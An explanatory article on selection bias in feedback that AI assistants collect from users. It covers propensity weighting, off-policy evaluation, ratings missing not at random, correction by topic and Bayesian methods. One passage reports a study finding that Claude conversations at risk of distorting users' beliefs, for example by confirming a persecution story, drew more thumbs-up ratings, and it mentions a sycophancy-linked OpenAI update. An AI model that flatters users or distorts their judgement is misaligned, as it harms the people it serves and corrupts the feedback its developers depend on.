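# Selection effects in the feedback that deployed AI assistants collect from users

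## What an assistant's logs record and what they leave out

Companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep records of what users type, what the assistant answers and what users do next. Some of these later actions seem to judge the answer, such as clicking a thumbs-up button, asking for a different answer or leaving a conversation halfway. Deployment feedback is the general term for anything users of a released assistant do that the company reads as a judgement of its answers. Companies use this feedback to check how the current model is doing, to choose between it and a possible successor, and to train new models.

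These records are not a random sample. Most answers never receive a rating. Dissatisfied users may rate more often than contented ones, or may leave without rating. Each prompt usually gets one answer, so the logs don't show what the user would have thought of other possible answers. A selection effect is the error that results when an analyst treats such a sample as representative. Researchers on recommender systems, which pick films, songs or adverts for people, encountered the same problem some fifteen years before chat assistants became popular, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

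### A service with three films

Suppose a streaming service offers a horror film, a romance and a drama. Its home page shows each visitor one film and records whether the visitor liked it. For now, assume that every visitor answers. The logging policy is the system that chose what users saw while the log was being collected. Here it picks at random, showing the horror film with probability 0.8, the romance with probability 0.2 and the drama with probability 0. These probabilities are the films' propensities. After 1,000 visits, the log holds 800 reactions to the horror film, 400 of them favourable, and 200 to the romance, 160 of them favourable.

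Overall, 56% of the reactions are favourable. That figure is right for the home page as it stands but wrong for nearly every other purpose. Visitors like the horror film 50% of the time and the romance 80% of the time, so the two films average 65%. The log's average is lower because the service showed the horror film four times as often as the romance.

Inverse propensity weighting repairs this by giving each record a weight of one divided by its probability of being in the log. A reaction to the horror film counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and a reaction to the romance 1/0.2 = 5 times. The 400 likes become 500 and the 160 become 800, which is what the service could have expected had it shown each film to all 1,000 visitors. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, took the method over from causal inference, on the reasoning that recommending a film to a person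 resembles giving a drug to a patient. For $U$ users and $I$ items their estimator is

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{U \cdot I}\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{observed}} \frac{\delta_{u,i}}{P_{u,i}}$$

where $\delta_{u,i}$ is whatever the analyst wants to average (a like, a star rating, the error of a prediction) and $P_{u,i}$ is the probability of observing that entry. An entry with probability $P$ turns up in a fraction $P$ of possible logs and counts $1/P$ when it does, so on average it contributes exactly its true value.

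The same trick answers a question about a home page that does not exist yet, which is the business of off-policy evaluation: estimating how a new system would do from data recorded under an old one. Each record now gets the new policy's probability divided by the old one's, as in the formula that *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) gives:

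$$\hat R(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_j \mid x_j)}{\mu(a_j \mid x_j)}\, r_j$$

Here $\mu$ is the logging policy, $\pi$ the new one, $a_j$ the film shown, $x_j$ the information the system had about the visitor and $r_j$ the reaction. If the new page would show the romance 80% of the time and the horror film 20%, the weights are 4 and 0.25. Without showing the new page to any visitor, we can then estimate its result as (160 × 4 + 400 × 0.25)/1,000 = 74%.

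Suppose the new page would show only the drama. Every record in the log gets a weight of zero, so the estimate is zero, whatever people think of the drama. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes this degenerate case, in which the estimate has no variance because it ignores all the data. The overlap condition rules this out by requiring that $\mu(a \mid x) > 0$ whenever $\pi(a \mid x) > 0$. Without overlap, the log contains no information about the reward of the missing choices, and weighting cannot supply it. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) calls the condition unreasonable for many real systems, since a service with a large film or music catalogue may give only a small percentage of it any chance of appearing.

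Even when overlap holds, the estimate can be too variable to be of much use. If the service had shown the romance with probability 0.01, about ten visitors in 1,000 would have seen it, each of their likes would count 100 times, and one person's change of mind would move the film's estimated approval by ten percentage points. Schnabel and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which the estimator is unbiased but more variable.

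### Ratings that are missing for a reason

The example so far assumes that every visitor answers, but most real visitors don't. Of the 200 who saw the romance, 160 liked it and 40 did not. If half of those who liked it leave a rating and a tenth of the others do, the log holds 80 favourable ratings and 4 unfavourable ones. About 95% of the logged ratings are then favourable, although 80% of viewers liked the film.

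*Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data* (Marlin and Zemel, 2009), following the statisticians Little and Rubin, defines ratings as missing at random if the probability that a rating is missing does not depend on its value or on the value of any other missing rating. Suppose 160 of 200 viewers like a romance film, and 50% of them rate it, compared with 10% of those who dislike it. The ratings are then missing not at random, and the service receives 84 of them, 80 positive. If the service knew both rating rates, it could correct for the difference by weighting the ratings. But it can't calculate those rates from its log, which doesn't include the opinions of viewers who didn't rate. The log would look the same if about 95% of viewers liked the film and 42% rated it regardless of their opinion. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing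 Data* (2026) contains the general result that when ratings are missing not at random, the observed ratings do not determine the true average unless the analyst adds an assumption about why people rate.

There is old and fairly good evidence that people rate selectively. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) reports a 2006 study in which users of Yahoo's LaunchCast internet radio each rated ten songs that researchers had drawn at random. Ratings of four and five stars were many times rarer than among the songs the same people had chosen to rate. In about 1,700 cases someone had rated the same song both ways, and the two ratings agreed well, so it is unlikely that people simply answer surveys more harshly. The gap reflects both selective rating and LaunchCast's practice of playing music to people's taste. A separate question covered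 only the decision to rate. Of 5,400 users, 94% said they very often rate a song they love, 78% a song they hate and 37% a song they feel neutral about.

Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems*, attribute the dip in the middle to the product's design. Rating was the only way listeners could change what the station played, so they had a reason to click when they felt strongly either way but not when they were indifferent. The percentages may not carry over to a chat assistant, where a user who wants something better can just type another message.

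Ignoring these selection effects can make a worse predictor look better. Schnabel and colleagues showed this in a test on film ratings in which they knew every true value. They revealed about 5% of the ratings, with a preference for high ones, and scored several deliberately faulty predictors. One predictor mistook some one-star films for five-star films, and its true average error was 0.102 stars. Another mistook four-star films for five-star films, and its true average error was 0.026 stars. The plain average over revealed ratings gave errors of 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictor look much more accurate. Inverse propensity weighting recovered the true errors, but the researchers had set the propensities themselves and could plug them in.

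Schnabel and colleagues distinguish two settings. In the experimental setting, the system controls what enters the data, so its operator can look up the probability that each item was included. In the observational setting, users help determine what enters the data, so these probabilities must be estimated, either from a small sample of ratings collected at random or by assuming that recorded features of users and items account for who rates what. An assistant's log is partly experimental and partly observational.

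### From films to answers

With an AI assistant, the answer corresponds to the film, and a user who has just typed a prompt corresponds to the visitor. The logging policy is the deployed model with its sampling settings, which control how random its choice of words is.

The data stored varies by product. In AI Studio, its developer workbench, Google keeps the rating or vote, any written comment, the model and parameters used, and, when users compare responses, the options they saw. OpenAI may train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. However, *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that if a user who has opted out rates an answer, the whole conversation may still be used for training. The only conversations available for training from these users are therefore ones they chose to rate.

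| Record in the assistant's log | Counterpart in the film service | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The visitor, and what the service knows of them | What the user wanted but did not type |
| Answer | The film shown | How the user would have taken other answers |
| Thumbs up or down | Star rating | What silent users thought |
| Regeneration | Skipping the film and asking for another | Whether the answer was bad or the user curious |
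| Copying the text | Pressing play | Whether the text proved any use |
| Follow-up message | The visitor's next search | Whether it is a correction or simply the next step |
| Side-by-side choice | Picking one of two films on offer | Whether either was any good |
| End of session | Closing the site | Whether the user finished or gave up |

The match is close enough for the formulas to carry over, and it breaks down in a few places that matter.

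The company can, in principle, compute the propensity of every answer, which is the probability that the model would produce it. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every candidate at each step. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole text. The company can do this only if it has kept the exact input, the model version and the settings. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) instead estimates propensities from the logs of a pilot, for two coarse choices, the tool the assistant used and the style it wrote in. It corrects separately for who gives ratings.

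A film service recommends from a catalogue, whereas an assistant can produce any possible text, so its propensities (the probabilities of giving particular answers) are much smaller. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a propensity of about seven in ten billion, and the inverse of that is too large to use as a weight without further work. Low-entropy sampling puts nearly all the probability on a few answers, which further reduces the overlap with another model.

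Users also write the prompts and often choose the model, so they have made several decisions before the model responds, whereas a visitor to the film service reacts to what it shows. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and then rates its summaries favourably. In coding, the difficulty of a project can affect both which assistant a developer opens and whether its patch works. The difference between two models' average scores would therefore partly reflect differences between their users.

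### Five filters

Five filters, acting in the following order, determine which of the things people might want from an assistant end up as log rows that include a judgement.

1. **Who uses the product.** ChatGPT had reached around 10% of the world's adults by July 2025, and its early adopters were disproportionately male, though that gap has since narrowed a great deal, according to beSpacific's *How People Use ChatGPT*, which reprints the abstract of a large usage study.
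2. **What they ask.** In that study, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations. Programming had a relatively small share, so an average over all ChatGPT conversations reveals little about how well the model writes code.
3. **Which answer the model samples.** The user sees one draw, or two in a side-by-side comparison.
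4. **Whether they react.** The buttons are voluntary. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, put the share of interactions that receive explicit feedback at often below a few percent.
5. **Whether they return.** This one acts on later logs. A user who gives up takes all future prompts along, and the distortion that comes from observing only those who stayed is called survivorship.

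A hypothetical example shows how the filters combine. A hundred people want to know whether they can deduct a home office from their taxes. Thirty have an account, and twelve of those think to ask the assistant. Ten get a correct answer and two a wrong one. One of the two clicks thumbs-down, and nobody else leaves a rating. The only rating in the log is therefore negative, although ten of the twelve answers were right. The two people with wrong answers then go back to asking an accountant, so next month's log contains fewer complaints and overstates the accuracy of a model that has not changed.

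The company can compute the probability of only one of the five, the sampling of the answer. It has to estimate the others or run an experiment.

### Three questions for one log

People put at least three different questions to these records, and the filters do not matter equally for each.

Ratings can be used to estimate how good the current model is across all its conversations. Morandi and Viswanathan write $Y = 1$ if a person would find an answer satisfactory and $R = 1$ if the user rated it. The goal is to estimate $\mathbb{E}[Y]$, the average over all answers, but the average rating estimates $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid R = 1]$, the average over rated answers. The two are equal if the decision to rate is unrelated to satisfaction. Who signed up and what they asked don't cause error here, because the target is the conversations that took place. They can cause error if someone uses the estimate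 to draw conclusions about the general public or about users who left.

Logs also leave out how a different model would have done. Jin and Syrgkanis define a model's value as $\mu(a) = \mathbb{E}[Y(\mathrm{do}(A=a))]$, the average outcome if the company gave model $a$ to the whole target population instead of letting people choose. They show that the company can determine this value by rerunning each model on stored prompts to see what it would have answered, and by running a small experiment that assigns models to users at random to learn how people judge such answers. The large log of self-chosen use makes the estimate more precise but isn't needed for the comparison to be valid. The result depends on assumptions, among them a form of overlap (the experiment must cover the kinds of answers the reruns produce) and single-round use. In a long conversation, the user's unrecorded circumstances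 shape what the model writes next, so the argument no longer holds.

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, then use human judgements to help adjust its behaviour. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method, in which developers train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning, the assistant then writes responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Companies usually combine several such scores, covering correctness and safety as well as approval, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one update that added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward model trained on a lopsided sample applies what it learned to every answer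 the assistant writes in training, including answers to the kinds of prompts that users rarely rate.

Even a complete log would not be enough for this last purpose. Sharma and colleagues studied Claude conversations in which the assistant risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for instance by confirming a persecution story or scripting private messages word for word. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline. These ratings come only from users who chose to give feedback, so silent users may have felt differently. But if every user had rated every answer and the pattern had held, the company would know what people approved of at the time and would still have to decide whether to train the assistant to produce it.

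## Estimating quality from thumbs ratings that few users give

A company that wants to know how many of its assistant's answers satisfied users will usually start with the thumbs ratings, since they are the plainest judgements in the log. Suppose one month's log holds 100,000 answers, of which users gave 1,720 a thumbs-up and 280 a thumbs-down. Then 2% of the answers have a rating, and 86% of the ratings are favourable. The company wants to know what share of all 100,000 answers, rated or not, satisfied the user.

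### Two numbers and three unknowns

Call that share $q$. Let $r_+$ be the rating rate of satisfied users and $r_-$ the rating rate of dissatisfied users. A fraction $q r_+$ of all answers then gets a thumbs-up and a fraction $(1-q) r_-$ gets a thumbs-down, assuming for now that people click the button that matches their opinion. The thumbs-up share among the ratings is

$$s = \frac{q\, r_+}{q\, r_+ + (1-q)\, r_-}$$

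The log gives $s$ (86%) and the denominator, which is the overall rating rate (2%). These provide two equations with three unknowns, $q$ and the two rating rates, so for almost any value of $q$, some pair of rating rates satisfies both equations.

| Assumption | Rating rate, satisfied | Rating rate, dissatisfied | Share satisfied ($q$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied users are five times likelier to rate | 1.8% | 8.9% | 97% |
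| Both groups are equally likely to rate | 2.0% | 2.0% | 86% |
| Satisfied users are five times likelier to rate | 3.1% | 0.6% | 55% |

Each row produces 1,720 thumbs-up and 280 thumbs-down, so the company can't tell from the log which row applies. Collecting more ratings from the same kind of users wouldn't help. With 2,000 ratings, the margin of error on the 86% is about 1.5 percentage points. With 200,000, it would be about 0.15 points, but the true share could still be 55% or 97%.

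If the company assumes nothing about who rates, it knows only that 1,720 users were satisfied and 280 were not. If all the silent users were dissatisfied, $q$ is 1.7%. If they were all satisfied, it is 99.7%. These worst-case bounds are 98 points apart, which is the share of answers without a rating, so they narrow only if a larger share of users rate. Under the mild assumption that neither satisfied nor dissatisfied users are more than three times as likely to rate as the other group, $q$ lies between 67% and 95%.

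The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning a share divided by its complement. Write $k = r_-/r_+$ for the tilt, the number of times likelier a dissatisfied user is to rate. Then

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = k \cdot \frac{s}{1-s}$$

A thumbs-up share of 86% corresponds to odds of about 6.1 to 1. If dissatisfied users are five times as likely to rate as satisfied ones ($k = 5$), the true odds are about 31 to 1, or 97% satisfied. The company therefore needs only the ratio of the two rating rates, not the rates themselves, so any evidence about that ratio is useful.

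### Which users rate

One large sample of ratings comes from OpenAI. Chatterji and colleagues drew one ChatGPT conversation in 10,000 from June 2024 to June 2025 and kept the cases in which a user had rated an answer and then sent another message. They needed the second message to check an automatic classifier that guesses satisfaction from what users write next. About 60,000 cases remained, and 86% of the ratings were thumbs-up. They warn that this sample may not fully represent all interactions. It leaves out users who rated an answer and then stopped. Some had presumably got what they came for and others had given up, so it's hard to guess whether the omission raises or lowers the 86%.

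The same study allows a rough estimate of the rating rate. ChatGPT's consumer users sent 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2,627 million a day in June 2025, or roughly 500 billion over the year. A sample of one in 10,000 would contain about 50 million messages. With 60,000 qualifying ratings, roughly one message in a thousand led to a rating and a further message. The full rating rate must be somewhat higher, since it includes ratings that no further message followed.

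In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) sampled 372 regular users of a coding assistant inside Google. These users gave thumbs ratings on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, spread over 2% of conversations. The researchers attributed the low rate to users' lack of motivation to interrupt their work.

At Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues sampled 563,612 rated Claude interactions from October 2024 to November 2025, of which 79.8% had a thumbs-up. They caution that users may be more likely to rate notably helpful or notably bad answers than ordinary ones. The monthly share of thumbs-ups rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, which raised the odds of a thumbs-up from 3.1 to 5.1. If dissatisfied users stayed equally likely to rate, relative to satisfied ones, the odds that a user was satisfied rose by about 65%. But the same rise would appear if satisfaction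 hadn't changed and dissatisfied users had become about 40% less likely to rate, relative to satisfied ones. The mix of rated conversations was also changing, with software development making up a shrinking share. To read the trend as a change in satisfaction, the company must therefore assume that the relative likelihood of rating stayed constant. This is a weaker assumption than it would need to estimate the level of satisfaction, because it doesn't have to know what that relative likelihood is.

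None of these samples shows whether satisfied or dissatisfied users are more likely to rate, because nobody knows what the users who didn't rate thought. Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, assume that dissatisfied users are more likely to. ChatGPT's 86% thumbs-up rate is consistent with that assumption. If it held for ChatGPT, the true share of satisfied users would be higher than 86%.

To measure how far ratings misrepresent overall quality, researchers must also judge the unrated answers. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports such judgments for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the American public on a website in August 2022. Nearly a third of users left at least one rating, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down were about equally common. Meta's researchers then paid crowdworkers to judge samples of the bot's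 answers as good or bad, with a majority vote of three workers deciding each answer. The workers judged 82.5% of the unrated answers good, compared with 89.7% of the answers users had liked and between 38% and 71% of the disliked ones, depending on the reason the user had given.

Multiplying these percentages by the number of answers in each group gives an estimate of how unevenly users rate good and bad answers. Crowdworkers judged about 82% of all answers good. Users rated about 3.3% of the good answers and 6.8% of the bad ones, so a bad answer was about twice as likely to get a rating. This supports the Cisco assumption for one product.

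In the BlenderBot 3 data, unequal rating rates explain only part of the gap. Thumbs-up made up 48% of the ratings, and $k$ would have to be about 5 for the formula to turn 48% into 82%, but the measured ratio is only 2. The rest of the gap comes from disagreement, since the crowdworkers approved of nearly half the answers that users had disliked. Many users may have clicked carelessly, or they may have known what they wanted when the crowdworkers didn't. Either way, a company that takes crowdworkers' judgements as the truth can't treat every thumbs-down as a bad answer. BlenderBot 3 was also a public demonstration, and by the researchers' count, around 30% of users held adversarial or toxic conversations. People who come to test a bot may rate differently from people who come to get work done.

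Other evidence suggests that feedback can overrepresent satisfied users. *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents* (2020) describes a system that asked users for feedback. Users who interrupted the system to end the exchange were mostly dissatisfied and never heard the question, which skewed the collected feedback towards satisfaction. However, most of the users who heard the question and didn't answer had been satisfied, which skewed it towards dissatisfaction. Among the LaunchCast radio listeners, more people said they very often rated songs they loved than said they very often rated songs they hated.

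It seems unwise to assume in advance whether a new product's thumbs ratings will overstate or understate its quality. The direction of the bias probably depends on what the buttons do, how much effort a click takes and what else an annoyed user can do, such as rephrasing the question.

### Correcting for topic

Part of the selection is easier to correct, because the company knows what users who left no rating asked about, even though it doesn't know what they thought of the answers. *Working with AI* (2025) is a Microsoft study of what people do with the Bing Copilot chatbot. The researchers drew about 100,000 conversations uniformly from all US traffic in the first nine months of 2024, and another 100,000 from conversations with at least one thumbs rating. They expected strong selection in which users rate which tasks, so they measured usage on the uniform sample and used the other sample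 only for the ratings.

A company that has records of all conversations as well as the ratings can estimate satisfaction within each topic from the ratings, then average the topics according to their share of all conversations. Statisticians call this post-stratification. Suppose 80,000 of 100,000 answers are translations, of which 90% satisfy the user, and 20,000 are coding answers, of which 50% do. Users rate 1% of the translations and 8% of the coding answers, regardless of how good they are. The company then has 800 ratings for translation, 720 of them favourable, and 1,600 for coding, 800 of them favourable. The overall thumbs-up share is 63%. Weighting the two topics by their true sizes gives 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%, which is the true satisfaction rate.

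Weighting by topic works because satisfied and dissatisfied users within a topic rate equally often. If dissatisfied coders are more likely to rate, the 50% for coding is already wrong, and weighting the topics differently won't correct it. Narrower topics help only to the extent that they separate satisfied users from dissatisfied ones.

### Adding an assumption about rating behaviour

Morandi and Viswanathan use post-stratification, then try to correct for the selection bias that remains within topics. They convert each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together, and a clustering algorithm turns the dense regions into topics. Each topic $c$ has a known share $\pi_c$ of the traffic and an unknown share $q_c$ of satisfactory answers. They want to estimate the overall share of satisfactory answers, $\sum_c \pi_c q_c$.

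They estimate the $q_c$ with a Bayesian model, which starts from a prior, a probability distribution for what the analyst believes about the unknowns before seeing the data, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. Their model is hierarchical, meaning the topics' values come from a common distribution, so the estimate for a topic with only five ratings is pulled towards the general average. Two priors in the informed version matter here. One is that satisfied users rate around 7% of answers, give or take a factor of 1.6. The other is that dissatisfied users are around 2.5 times as likely to rate, give or take a factor of 1.8. The prior on quality itself is vague.

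Morandi and Viswanathan tested this method with simulated user ratings. They took 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored each answer from 1 to 10, and counted a score of 7 or more as satisfactory. By that measure, 62.5% of the answers were satisfactory. A simulator then decided which answers received a rating. It gave each topic a base rating rate between 2% and 12%, and multiplied this rate by a factor between 1 and 10 for unsatisfactory answers. The clustering algorithm could not place about half of the answers in any topic, and the researchers dropped those. In a real product, the quality of those answers would probably matter too.

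| Method | What it assumes about raters | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of ratings | No selection at all | 26% | |
| Weighting by topic | No tilt within a topic | 38% | |
| Bayesian model by topic | No tilt within a topic | 36% | 33–40% |
| Bayesian, one pair of rating rates for every topic | Same tilt everywhere | 85% | 83–86% |
| Bayesian, separate rates per topic, weak priors | Almost nothing | 30% | 14–53% |
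| Bayesian, separate rates per topic, informed priors | Roughly 7%, and a tilt of roughly 2.5 | 55% | 38–72% |

The weighting and the topic model land almost in the same place, since neither allows for a tilt. The 85% is more interesting. If every topic has the same $r_+$ and $r_-$, the log really can determine $q$, because a second topic adds two equations and only one unknown. Say that 1.8% of recipe answers get a thumbs-up and 0.4% a thumbs-down, while for legal questions the figures are 1.2% and 1.6%. Satisfied and dissatisfied users must add up to everyone in each topic, so with rates in per cent

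$$\frac{1.8}{r_+} + \frac{0.4}{r_-} = 1, \qquad \frac{1.2}{r_+} + \frac{1.6}{r_-} = 1$$

The solution is $r_+ = 2\%$ and $r_- = 4\%$, which makes 90% of recipe users and 60% of legal users satisfied. But suppose that satisfied legal users rate at 3%. Their thumbs-up figure is then 1.8%, the same as for recipes, and both equations hold only if $r_-$ is infinite, which would imply that everybody is satisfied in both topics. The problem is therefore solvable if the rates are identical across topics, but even a modest difference between them can make the answer badly wrong. In the simulation the rates differed by topic, and the model overshot by 22 points.

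The informed model did best, with an estimate of 55%. In the simulated log, users gave a thumbs-up to about 4.4% of answers and a thumbs-down to about 12.3%. If satisfied users rate 7% of the time, then 4.4/7, or about 62%, of answers were satisfactory. If dissatisfied users are 2.5 times as likely to rate, the odds formula gives about 47%. The model's estimate falls between the two. The simulator drew the basic rating rates from a range whose average is 7%, which is also the centre of the prior, and Morandi and Viswanathan say that they calibrated this default on a window of data from the simulator. The experiment therefore shows that the arithmetic works when the analyst already has a good idea of how people rate, but it can't show that an analyst at a real company has one.

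They also repeated the simulation 50 times with new random rating rates. The informed model's interval contained the true value every time, but the typical interval was 40 points wide, which is too wide to choose between two versions of a model that differ by a few points. The simulated users also rated 17% of the answers, a far larger share than users rated in any of the products above.

### When the assumed tilt is wrong

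The simulations covered tilts from none to 30. With no tilt, the plain average was off by 2.5 points and the informed model by 12.5, so correcting for a tilt that didn't exist made the estimate worse. Morandi and Viswanathan did not simulate cases where satisfied users were more likely to rate, but the effect can easily be worked out from the odds formula.

In the earlier example of 100,000 answers with 86% thumbs-up, if satisfied users were 2.5 times likelier to rate, the true share would be 71%. An analyst who assumed the Cisco tilt of 2.5, with dissatisfied users likelier to rate, would multiply the odds instead of dividing them and get 94%. The plain average would be 15 points too high, and the corrected one 23 points too high. As a rule of thumb, assuming a tilt of 2.5 brings the odds closer to the truth only if the real tilt in that direction is above about 1.6, the square root of 2.5.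 The correction would therefore help if the tilt were 2, as estimated for BlenderBot 3, but would make the estimate worse for a product where both groups rate equally often.

The other prior works no better on this log. Only 1.72% of the answers have a thumbs-up, so if satisfied users rated 7% of the time, just 25% of the answers would be satisfactory, compared with 94% under the first prior.

Morandi and Viswanathan tell operators to recalibrate, with a recipe that needs only the figures on a dashboard. The operator provisionally assumes that about half of all answers are satisfactory, then centres the prior for $r_+$ on twice the thumbs-up rate and the prior for the tilt on the number of thumbs-down divided by the number of thumbs-up. In their example, 5% of answers have a thumbs-up and 10% a thumbs-down, so $r_+$ is 10% and the tilt is 2. Putting these back into the equations gives $q$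 = 5/10, or 50%. The recipe gives 50% for every log, including the one with 86% thumbs-up, because it starts by assuming that half of the answers are satisfactory.

They argue that the recipe isn't circular, since any true share between 30% and 70% would lead to similar settings and the priors are wide enough to absorb the difference. This is a fair defence of the interval's width, but not of the estimate at its centre. With a single topic, the log holds only the two rates that the operator has already used to set the priors, so the data can't move the estimate away from 50%. Differences between topics add some information, but only with further assumptions about how similar the topics are. The true share may also fall outside the 30% to 70% range, since a good commercial assistant might well satisfy more than 70% of its users.

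Morandi and Viswanathan cite a deployed system with a naive quality of 34% and a "recovered" true quality of 83% as evidence that the problem is large in practice. Their source is *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025), a defensive publication, which discloses an invention so that nobody else can patent it. Morandi is an author of both. The word "recovered" suggests that the 83% is itself the output of a correction, in which case it can't be used to check one. If differences in rating rates explained the whole gap, dissatisfied users would have to be more than 9 times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, well above the range of 1.4 to 4.6 that Morandi and Viswanathan treat as typical in their prior. Differences between topics may account for some of the gap. Until someone publishes an independent measurement, the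 83% is best treated as a claim about one unnamed system.

### Judging a random sample of answers

Morandi and Viswanathan also mention a remedy that doesn't depend on beliefs about raters. The company has people judge the quality of a small set of answers, then compares the model's estimate with their judgments. If the set is drawn at random from all answers, it gives an estimate of $q$ without using the thumbs. For example, if reviewers judge 400 random answers from the log and approve of 80%, the margin of error is about 4 points, which is much more precise than a range from 55% to 97%.

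The company can also use the reviews to estimate the tilt. The odds that a user is satisfied are 4 to 1 among all answers and 6.1 to 1 among rated answers, which gives $k = 0.65$, so satisfied users are about 1.5 times as likely to rate. The company can apply that number to next month's ratings without new reviews, as long as the buttons, the users and their habits stay much the same. It should repeat the reviews after any redesign.

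Human review costs money, and it also raises a privacy problem because reviewers have to read conversations that users may have thought were private. Chatterji and colleagues worked under a rule that no researcher saw any user's messages, so they used a public collection of chats for their human labels. A company with a similar rule would need an exception or volunteers, who are also a selected sample.

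Reviewers also measure something slightly different from user satisfaction. The BlenderBot 3 crowdworkers approved of almost half the answers that users had disliked, but neither group was necessarily wrong. A reviewer can check, for example, whether a recipe makes sense but not whether the user has an oven. To find out what users thought, the company has to ask a random sample of them.

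## Asking users for a rating instead of waiting for one

Ratings that users give unprompted, such as by clicking a thumbs button beside an answer, are unsolicited. Ratings are solicited when the product asks for them, for example in an occasional survey, at the end of a conversation, or by having the user choose between two answers. The company can then choose whom to ask, including at random, but it still doesn't control who replies.

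### Requests in real products

Relativity's *Feedback options (Advanced Access)* describes both ways of collecting feedback in aiR Assist, an assistant in the company's legal document software. Users can give any answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and add a comment. Occasionally they also see a dialog asking how helpful the assistant's responses were for completing their task, with five options from "Not helpful" to "Very helpful".

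These two scores could differ even if every user replied to both. Users rate a single answer with the thumbs and a task in the survey, and someone may reject two answers before finishing a task. Only one of the five survey options is plainly negative, so the share of positive replies depends heavily on whether Relativity counts "Slightly helpful" as positive.

Microsoft also combines the channels in Copilot Studio, its tool for companies to build their own assistants. End users can rate single answers with a thumbs up or down, and may be asked at the end of a conversation to rate their experience from 1 to 5. According to Microsoft's *Analyze your copilot's customer satisfaction metrics (preview)*, the average score covers only the sessions in which customers replied. A separate chart shows the percentage of surveys that customers completed.

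In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, users sometimes see the question "How is Claude doing this session?". According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Anthropic records only the rating and can't use it to train models. Users can dismiss the question, turn it off or set the probability that it appears, so the people who most dislike interruptions can remove themselves from the sample. Because the rating arrives without the conversation, Anthropic can't weight ratings by topic. Claude Code may then ask separately for permission to see the transcript, but the users who agree are again a selected group.

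### Why people leave the button alone

In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 about its feedback features. At the time, users could click thumbs up or thumbs down, add a written comment and, after regenerating an answer, mark the new one as better, worse or the same. They recruited respondents through social media, forums for ChatGPT users and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35 and 63% were men.

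Of the respondents, 76% had given a thumbs rating, 63% had compared a regenerated answer with the original and 29% had written a comment. More than half of those who used the thumbs said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. That is hard to reconcile with the roughly one message in a thousand that the OpenAI study implies, even allowing for many messages per visit. Recruitment probably explains much of the gap, since the researchers sought people who had given feedback and screened the Prolific volunteers with a question about it. They say their sample doesn't represent ChatGPT users in general, so the 76% isn't a response rate.

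Of the 78 survey respondents who explained why they had never given feedback, 27 didn't know the option existed and 7 weren't sure how to use it. Another 21 lacked time or interest, and 17 were satisfied and had felt no need. Only one was dissatisfied and thought feedback would change nothing. A visible request would reach the 34 people who didn't know about the buttons or how to use them, and it might reach some of the satisfied ones too. The answers are only weak evidence that ChatGPT users who gave no feedback were mostly content, because the sample is small and people who had given up on the product would have been less likely to take the survey.

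Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that the interface also shapes what people say, because it encourages quick, individual ratings of performance and discourages discussion among users. Among the 152 respondents who had written comments, the leading motive was to contribute to AI development. Social or ethical concerns ranked last of the listed motives, although OpenAI had asked for reports of harmful outputs when it launched ChatGPT. This fits their argument, but every respondent used the same interface, so the survey can't separate the effect of the design from what these users already cared about.

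### What a random invitation fixes

Suppose a company draws 10,000 answers at random and asks the user who received each one whether it was satisfactory. Every answer then has the same known chance of leading to a request, whether or not the user has ever noticed the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The probability that an answer gets rated this way is the probability of a request, which the company sets, multiplied by the probability that the user replies, which the company doesn't know.

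If 8% of 10,000 users reply to a rating request and 75% of the replies are positive, the share of all users who are satisfied could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the 9,200 who didn't reply are satisfied, to 98%, if all of them are. If 60% replied, again with 75% positive, the range would be 45% to 85%.

The invitation alone therefore gives bounds only slightly narrower than those from the thumbs. But the company knows who in its random sample didn't reply, so it can follow up with some of them.

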